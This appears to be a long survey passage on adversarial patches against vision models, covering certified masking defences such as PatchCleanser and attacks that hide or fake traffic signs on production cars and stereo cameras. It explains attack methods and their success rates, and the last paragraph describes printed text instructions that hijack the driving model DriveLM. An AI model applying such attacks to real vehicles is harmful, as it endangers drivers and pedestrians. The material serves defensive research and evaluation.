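A random patch barely affected LaWAM, so almost all of the drop came from the computed pattern, even though the attackers had never used LaWAM's weights. With an earlier patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), LaWAM still completed 81% of the same tasks. The attacker can also choose which object the robot fails to handle by moving the patch under it, without computing a new one. These tasks all ran in a simulator that adjusts for perspective and for objects in front of the patch. Given how far attack success fell between simple simulations and REAP, the attack could succeed much less often on a real table.

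## Certified defence against patches

The patch detectors in the last section have to recognise a patch, so an attacker can try to design one that they miss. A certified defence gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the patch looks like. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one that works with any image classifier. For 62.1% of ImageNet test images, it returns the right label whatever the content or position of a square patch covering 2% of the image, even if the attacker knows the classifier's weights and every detail of the defence.

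Robustness to patches is easier to prove than robustness to small changes across the whole picture, because a patch leaves most of the picture unchanged. If the defender blanks out the region the patch covers, the result is identical to the clean picture with the same region blanked out. The defender can then run the classifier on this blanked-out picture to see how it is labelled.

A patch is hard to defend against because the defender doesn't know where it is. Blanking out every possible place in turn produces at least one view without the patch, but also many that the attacker may control, so the defender has to work out which to trust.

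### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser uses a fixed set of square masks, placed so that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it lies. It then works like this:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and take each mask that gave a different one. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify these views. If they all give the same label, return it.
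3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier label it "cat". The classifier still labels most of the single-mask views "cat". It labels the view whose mask covers the patch "dog", and happens to label one whose mask covers half of the patch "fox". Adding a second mask to the "dog" view doesn't change its label, because the patch is already covered. When a second mask on the "fox" view covers the rest of the patch, the label changes to "dog". The defence therefore rejects "fox" and returns "dog".

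The guarantee holds for every picture whose clean version the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may be the same mask twice, so this includes every single mask. Let C be a mask that covers the patch. Any view that includes C is the same as a view of the clean picture, so its label is right. PatchCleanser could return a wrong label in only three ways, and C rules out each of them:

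- In step 1, all the single-mask labels would have to be wrong, but the label under C is right.
- In step 2, some mask's two-mask views would all have to give the same wrong label. One of those views adds C, so its label is right.
- In step 3, the most common label would have to be wrong. C would then be one of the masks that disagreed with it. All the two-mask views that include C are right, so step 2 would already have returned the right label.

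The proof uses only the network's labels on these views, so it holds for any network design. Unlike randomised smoothing, the method also has no chance of producing a false certificate.

To certify a picture, a tester runs the classifier on the clean version under every pair of masks, without simulating any attack. This requires knowing the right label, so the certified percentage describes a set of labelled test pictures and doesn't guarantee the answer for a new photograph. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with its accuracy under attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy was 77.2% under an attack with the patch in one random position and 69.9% under a longer attack that tried ten positions. Its certified accuracy was 63.6%.

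### How large the masks must be

On a picture n pixels wide, with a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each axis, the distance s between masks and their width m are

s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

For a 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions, s is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and m is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last moved back to fit inside the picture. A patch that extends past the right edge of the first mask must start at pixel 33 or later, and the second mask starts at pixel 33. The same reasoning applies to each later pair of masks, so at least one mask always covers the whole patch.

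Six positions on each axis make 36 masks and 630 pairs of different masks, so certification takes 666 runs of the classifier. Each mask hides 8% of the picture, and a pair hides up to 16%.

An unaltered picture usually needs only the first 36 runs, because their labels agree, and takes 0.67 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 seconds for the undefended network. An attacked picture can require all 666 runs. Using two mask positions per axis instead of six reduces the average to 0.08 seconds, but each mask is then 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture, and certified accuracy falls to 44.3%.

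The paper's appendix gives a second round that needs less computation. It takes two masks that produce different labels, applies both together and uses the resulting label to decide which one to eliminate. A mask that covers the patch is never eliminated, because every view that includes it is labelled correctly. With 36 masks, this method takes at most 71 runs and certifies exactly the same pictures, though clean accuracy is slightly lower.

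### Earlier routes and their accuracy

Ping-Yeh Chiang and colleagues (2020) developed the first certified defence against patches, using interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 it certified 30.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. Training required too much computation for ImageNet.

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi (2020) classified narrow strips of the picture separately and chose the label with the most votes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, explain how such defences count votes. If a patch can touch at most Δ strips, the attacker can move at most Δ votes from the right label to a rival, so the right label is safe if it leads by more than 2Δ votes. For example, if there are 224 strips, one starting at each column and each 20 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches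 up to 51 of them, so the right label has to lead by more than 102 votes. Narrower strips would reduce that number, but each would show even less of the object.

PatchGuard (2021) uses networks with small receptive fields, so each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, and the defence discards suspicious groups of them. As with the strips, the weakness is that a network limited to small pieces of the picture recognises fewer objects.

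The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. The clean figures are for the settings that defend against a 2% patch. ResNet and ViT are standard types of network.

| Defence | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes over strips | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
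| PatchCleanser with ViT | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |

The same ViT without a defence scores 84.8%, so PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. Its certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image is higher than PatchGuard's accuracy on unaltered images. Most of this advantage comes from the fact that PatchCleanser can use a modern classifier intact.

The classifier's accuracy on partly masked images limits PatchCleanser. Certified accuracy is lower for small objects, which a mask can hide completely. It also ranges by class from 100% for hamsters to 4% for screens. Training on images with random squares blanked out raised the ResNet's certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image from 41.6% to 53.0%, but the ViT's only from 59.4% to 62.1%.

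Voting is still useful when the right label only has to stay among the top k, as may be the case in a shopping app that lists several possible products. PatchCleanser's masking proof covers only the top answer, but CostCert, a voting defence by Zhou and colleagues, guarantees a place among the top k labels. Suppose "panda" has 9 votes and "dog" and "cat" have 4 each, and the attacker controls 3 of the panda votes. PatchGuard's method compares panda with each rival separately and gives that rival all 3 votes. The score is then 7 to 6 against panda both times, so the method cannot rule out panda falling to third. But the attacker has only 3 votes in total, and raising both rivals to 6 would take 4, so panda is certain to stay in the top two. With a 96-pixel patch, PatchGuard can no longer certify any ImageNet pictures, while CostCert certifies up to 57.3% of them, depending on k.

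### CertMask's missing proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% at a patch size of 2%, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's, with only one round of masking. It places the masks so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

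The defence relies on the k masks that cover the patch all giving the right label and the other masks all giving a wrong one, but the attacker can leave some of the others right. The 2% test needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks by the paper's formula. Suppose the picture shows a dog. The six views with the patch covered are classified as "dog", as is one other view, and the remaining 1,169 are classified as "cat". "Dog" appears seven times, so no label appears exactly six times, and the defence returns "cat".

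An attacker probably wouldn't have to plan this. Neighbouring masks are only 5 to 8 pixels apart, so several of them leave just a thin strip of the patch visible, which is often too little to fool the classifier. The right label would then appear more than six times.

No other rule based only on single-mask labels would fix the problem. Suppose the model labels the picture "dog" under the masks that cover place A, "cat" under those that cover place B, and "fox" under all the rest. If we know only that the clean picture keeps its label under any one mask, the picture could be a dog with a patch at A or a cat with a patch at B. PatchCleanser's second round can distinguish the two cases. If the patch is at A, adding a mask over A to the "cat" view changes its label to "dog", while no second mask changes the label of the "dog" view.

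The proofs in *CertMask* concern where the masks go and how many are needed, but none shows that the rule returns the right label. The computation needed for certification grows only in proportion to the number of masks, so it can't include a check of every pair. The 75.5% therefore doesn't guarantee correct answers, and the 13.4-point improvement probably reflects an easier test. The claimed saving in computation is doubtful too, because 1,176 runs are more than PatchCleanser needs in the worst case. Lyu and colleagues also cite an earlier defence, MSGreedyCutout, whose certified accuracy of 64.9% is a more plausible improvement.

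### Guaranteed recovery and guaranteed detection

PatchCleanser offers recovery, meaning that the system returns the right label despite the patch. A single round of masking is enough for the weaker guarantee of detection, under which the system may return a wrong label, but only with a warning. The simplest detector warns whenever any single-mask view has a different label from the unmasked picture. If the clean picture keeps its right label under every mask, the view whose mask covers the patch will also get the right label, so a wrong label on the unmasked picture will always trigger a warning.

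Xiang and colleagues ran an earlier detector of this kind, Minority Reports, with PatchCleanser's masks. Its certified accuracy at 2% went as high as 74.3%, close to CertMask's figure. But the two guarantees aren't interchangeable, because an attacker can trigger the detector's warning at will. A guard at a checkpoint can look at the flagged picture, but in a driverless car there may be nobody to do so.

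Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extended detection to pictures that the classifier mislabels under some masks. Their system, HiCert, also warns if the classifier's confidence in any masked view is below a threshold. It certifies a clean picture if the confidence in every mislabelled view is below that threshold. If an attacker's patch then causes a wrong answer, the mask that covers the patch gives either the right label, which contradicts that answer, or a label with low confidence, and HiCert warns in both cases.

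The rule is sound, but it also produces alerts on unaltered pictures. The table shows results on ImageNet for a 2% patch and a classifier with 82.5% clean accuracy. The false alert column is a share of the clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and the other two columns are shares of all pictures.

| Confidence threshold | Certified accuracy | False alerts | Right, certified and no warning |
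|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple detector) | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At a threshold of 1, HiCert would certify and warn about every picture. A certified accuracy for detection therefore means little without the rate of false alerts. The warnings still have some value because they also catch ordinary mistakes. At a threshold of 0.8, 97.5% of the clean pictures that pass without a warning have the right label, compared with 91.3% for the simple detector. Whether that justifies warnings on nearly half of the correctly labelled pictures depends on how much disruption a warning causes.

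### Certificates for pictures that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser certifies clean test pictures before deployment. A user then gets a label for a new picture but can't tell whether the guarantee applies to that picture. Running the two-mask check on it doesn't help. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that a picture whose patch fools the classifier always fails this check, because covering the patch with a mask changes the label.

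Their defence, MRCert, can issue a certificate for such a picture. The certificate guarantees that adding one more patch would not change the answer. The clean original is itself only one patch away from the attacked picture, since an "attacker" could put the original pixels back. The answer for the attacked picture must therefore be the same as for the original. (If the system gets the original wrong, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer.)

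MRCert needs more masks to do this. It first tests whether every pair of masks leaves the label unchanged. If any pair changes it, MRCert looks for one mask after which no two further masks change the label, and returns the label under that mask. It issues a certificate if three further masks don't change the label either. A clean picture that keeps its label under every set of four masks will get the right answer and a certificate after any single-patch attack.

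In this test, 15.6% of ImageNet pictures pass with a patch covering 2% of the image, and 38.7% pass with a patch covering 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 pictures with real patches. Among the attacked pictures that an undefended classifier got wrong, MRCert returned a certified right answer for 24.8% at the larger patch size and 35.1% at the smaller. PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, gave more right answers overall, 62.2% against MRCert's 49.0% at the larger size, but it can't certify any of them, so a user can't tell which ones to rely on.

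### What the certificate assumes

All these masking guarantees hold only within set limits on the number, shape and size of patches. If the attacker exceeds those limits, there may be no mask that covers the patch.

A defender can guard against more patch shapes or more patches, but certified accuracy falls. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover any rectangle that fills up to 1% of the picture, including strips one pixel high. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch to 49.8% for any such rectangle. For two square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one square of 2%. Certification against two patches requires right answers under every combination of four masks. In the *MRCert* tests, PatchCURE could not certify any picture against two 48-pixel patches.

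Size is harder to limit, because the proof assumes a maximum patch size in pixels, and a printed sticker takes up more pixels as the camera gets closer. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide from 10 metres away is 64 pixels wide from 5 metres and fills four times the area in the image. PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks would then cover the sticker only if one happened to line up with it exactly, so the 62.1% figure no longer applies.

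If the defender plans for a 64-pixel patch from the start and uses the same number of masks, certified accuracy is 46.1%, so allowing for half the distance lowers it by 16 points. For a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy is 20.5%. Overestimating the patch size barely affects clean accuracy, so it is much safer than underestimating.

Cropping the picture to the object would remove most of the effect of distance, because a sticker fills the same share of a sign from near and far. But the permitted sticker is then small. If a 30-inch-wide sign fills the 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch is only 4.3 inches across, whereas the smaller patch in the REAP tests, at 10 inches, would be 75 pixels wide.

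In a camera image, a patch can also affect pixels beyond its edges. Blur and resizing mix it into neighbouring pixels, which slightly larger masks could cover. A bright patch that changes the camera's exposure could alter every pixel in the picture, and no mask covers them all. PatchCleanser's proof also doesn't extend to the detector that has to supply the crop. If a hiding attack makes the detector miss the sign, the classifier never receives a picture to label.

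## Sign-hiding patches on production cars

New cars often come with traffic sign recognition, which uses a camera behind the windscreen to find road signs and shows them on the dashboard. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues found evidence of the feature in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. A patch that hides a stop sign could leave a driver who relies on the system without a warning, or prevent a car that reacts to signs by itself from slowing down. Such patches work well on research detectors, and Wang, Xie and colleagues tested them on four production cars.

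### Early demonstrations

Earlier tests on real cars used only one or two vehicles each, and most made the car misread something rather than fail to detect it. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes stickers on the road that made Tesla's Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time by steering or braking.

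In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues altered speed limit signs to fool a production car whose software they could not inspect. They showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed them from many positions and kept those that fooled a second classifier more than 90% of the time. They then selected the best of these by hand, printed them and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. This count includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute.

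In a test published in 2020, the security company McAfee extended the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign with a strip of black tape about 2 inches long. The Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85. The cruise control then began to accelerate, and the testers braked. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not seem to misread the sign, but McAfee tested it only briefly.

A car can also react to a false sign that appears for only a moment. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road.

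### Thirty combinations on a rooftop

For the four-car study, the team chose three attacks that had already hidden printed signs from detectors other than the ones used to compute them:

- RP2 is the version of the stop-sign stickers that members of the original team adapted for detectors in 2018.
- SIB comes from a 2019 paper called *Seeing isn't Believing*.
- FTE comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which also reports a successful hiding attack on one 2021 car.

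Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original developers, because none of them had released their code. Against the original research detectors, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% as published), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failures that followed.

The attacks on the cars were transfer attacks, with patches computed on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. The patches targeted two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. The team tested four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the team doesn't say which four, or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which makes five pairs of car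 and sign. Testing three attacks and two surrogates on each pair gave 30 combinations.

The team ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, making three drives for each combination. Each drive began about 50 metres from the sign and continued past it at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and while passing a speed limit sign. Without a patch, all four cars recognised the signs every time.

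Only two of the 30 combinations ever worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers.

| Attack | Published transfer success | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

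The published success rates were a poor guide to how the attacks performed on the cars. RP2 had the lowest rate but hid the stop sign from one car every time, while FTE had the highest rate and failed on all four cars.

The 6.67% also isn't an attacker's chance of success, because someone who wants to fool a particular car model can rent one, try several patches and use whichever works. One of the five pairs of car and sign was vulnerable to an attacker who did this, and the attack on it was reliable.

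### Cars that remember signs

The team then investigated why attacks that worked on research models so often failed on the cars. They parked each car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, took the sign away and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past where the sign had been. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for at most 3 seconds. Those three cars stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after passing that location.

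This memory makes hiding a sign harder. A patch that works for most of the approach still fails if the car detects the sign once, because the dashboard will then show it. The same memory helps attacks that use a false sign, since a single detection puts that sign on the dashboard.

Ningfei Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major cause of the low success rate, but their results show that it can't be the only one. All six attacks on the car without sign memory failed, and the one car that the patches fooled had sign memory. The patches may have transferred badly to the cars' detectors. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the dashboard doesn't show how many camera frames a patch fooled.

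### From frames to drives

Most earlier studies measured model-level success, the share of frames in which the attack fooled the detector. Drivers care about system-level success, which depends on whether the dashboard shows the right sign. The two measures can differ completely in cars with sign memory.

Suppose a patch never fools the detector during the first half of the approach and always fools it during the second, and the car remembers any sign it detects. The patch's model-level success is 50% because it fools half the frames. An attack meant to hide a sign would succeed 0% of the time, because the car detects the sign in the first half, while one meant to show a false sign would succeed 100% of the time, because the car detects the false sign in the second half.

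For the general case, divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. Let pᵢ be the chance that the attack works in stretch i. If the stretches are independent, then

hiding succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

If a patch has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each of ten stretches, it hides the sign in all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To hide the sign throughout 90% of drives, it would have to work about 99% of the time in each stretch. A false sign that works 10% of the time in each stretch succeeds in at least one stretch on about 65% of drives.

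A defence against hiding has to restore the sign in only one stretch, whereas a defence against false signs has to block them in every stretch.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a patch that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. In the extreme case, a patch might work throughout 90% of drives and fail throughout the rest, perhaps because of the light. Hiding attacks and false signs would then both succeed 90% of the time. The formulas therefore probably exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of attack, although a false sign would still succeed at least as often as a hiding attack that has the same chance of working in each stretch.

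### Earlier attacks rescored

The team printed stop-sign patches for all three attacks, filmed them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and scored them both ways. The white-box columns give results on the detector used to compute each attack, and the transfer columns give averages over six other research models.

| Hiding attack | White-box, frames | White-box, rescored | Transfer, frames | Transfer, rescored |
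|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the white-box test, RP2 fooled the detector in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so its average success rate overstates how well it works at close range. A car with sign memory would probably detect the sign at that range and display it in time.

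SIB also has a version that produces false stop signs. In the white-box test, it was much weaker than the hiding version by the usual measure, fooling only about a third as many frames. After rescoring, however, it succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 45.1% for hiding. In the transfer test, the rescored figures were 64.2% for false signs and 12.4% for hiding.

Rescoring can also erase most of an apparent advance. SIB nests a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. When Wang, Xie and colleagues added this nesting to RP2's false signs, the share of frames fooled rose by about 22 percentage points. But the rescored success rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the original signs already fooled the detector at some point on nearly every approach.

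The rescored figures depend heavily on how quickly a car memorises a sign. The team knew from its tests only that one second is enough, so it averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. For the white-box SIB attack at 30 mph, the team's formula gives a success rate of 70% if memorising takes a full second and 0.1% if it takes 0.05 seconds. Because the 45.1% in the table is a rough average over such different possibilities, the ranking of sign-hiding and false-sign attacks is more dependable than the exact values.

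### How far the car results reach

Three drives per combination is a small sample. A patch that works half the time would fail all three drives one time in eight, so some of the 28 failed combinations might occasionally succeed. But they are unlikely to all be moderately good attacks, because if each had even a 10% chance of success per drive, the probability of 84 failures in 84 drives would be about 1 in 7,000. The team explains that more drives would have taken long enough for the daylight to change between tests.

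The low speed probably made hiding the sign harder. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph, and just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If memorising a sign takes one second and a patch works 90% of the time in each second, the formula gives a success rate of 24% at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The 6.67% figure may therefore understate the danger on a real road.

The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure looks too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands. The team tested only four of those brands, with one model from each, and a brand may use different cameras in different models. The team ran all the tests in bright sunlight, using patches from three attacks that were about three to seven years old when the study appeared.

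The study rules out map data about the signs as an explanation for the failures, because the signs stood temporarily on a car park roof, where no map would show them.

### DiffSign

The car tests covered only attacks that hide signs. If one detection is enough for a car to register a sign, false signs should work better than hiding real ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study with two of the same researchers, found that they do. It presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector reports as road signs.

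The attacker describes a sign in words but replaces a part that people rely on. For a stop sign, the description might ask for a painted ghost in place of the word "STOP". The generator produces a picture, and the attack adjusts the generator's inputs to achieve two things:

- A surrogate detector, YOLO v5, should report the chosen sign with high confidence.
- CLIP, the model that compares images with text, should find that the picture matches the replacement, in this case the ghost.

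The attack exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise signs. When Ma and colleagues removed only the text from a stop sign, 19% of people still identified it as a stop sign, while the detector did so 82% of the time.

The pictures, printed as posters 60 cm square, worked in 83.3% of frames on research detectors across various distances, angles and light levels. The false stop sign worked much less often at night, in 47.8% of frames, while the false 5 km/h speed limit sign still worked in 96.6%.

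Ma and colleagues then tested DiffSign on the sign recognition systems of two production cars from unnamed leading brands. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" warning, placed in front of the car or to the side. They drove past ten times in each scenario and moved the car away between drives to clear its memory. The dashboard or central screen showed the false sign on 97% of drives.

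Sign memory is only one possible reason for the sharp contrast with 6.67%. DiffSign is also a newer attack, and the two studies used different signs and possibly different cars. Ma and colleagues didn't try any older false signs on the production cars, so those might also have worked. Their result covers two systems and two types of sign, not including the stop sign, which could make a car brake in traffic.

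The posters are also more conspicuous than the idea suggests. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought a DiffSign picture showed a real sign, but just 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life, though this was still far better than the 12% for SIB and 14% for FTE.

### From the dashboard to the brakes

A false sign on a dashboard may mislead a driver, but it doesn't necessarily change how the car drives. Tests in driving simulators have examined whether false signs do this, and a single detection is often not enough. Ma and colleagues put false stop signs in front of a simulated self-driving car. DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, whereas SIB and another older attack never did. The car detected the signs from the older attacks only at short range, too late to affect its decision.

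*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar gap for patches on the road surface. In simulation, a patch made one driving program stop the car only if the attacker had adjusted the patch for the simulator's lighting. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore T-shirts with patches meant to look like stop signs to a car. Several patches often fooled the detector without making the car stop, and the researchers could not yet explain why.

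These results limit what the sign-memory formulas can predict, because the formulas describe systems that store a sign after one brief detection. A car that also checks whether a sign persists, or whether it still has room to stop, would be harder to fool with a false sign than the formulas imply.

### Depth cameras and written instructions

Some attacks on commercial cameras don't target the recognition of objects at all. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. The camera's software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones:

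distance = constant / shift

Repeating patterns can cause errors in measured distance because each stripe looks like the next. In an example with invented numbers, an object's shift in pixels is 84 divided by its distance in metres, so an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 12.4 or 4.4 pixels, which would make the object seem 6.8 or 19 metres away.

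Bhupathiraju and colleagues used visual patterns to make obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther from or 12 metres closer to the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

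The attack needs no gradients or surrogate model, and it works on conventional matching algorithms as well as neural networks. Even if a car maker trained its sign detector to withstand every patch in this section, the car could therefore still brake for a striped pattern. The researchers propose changing the depth software to recognise repeating patterns and reject the false matches.

Printed instructions can also mislead models that read text as well as images. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used instructions such as "Turn left", which succeeded 81.8% of the time on the driving model DriveLM, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.
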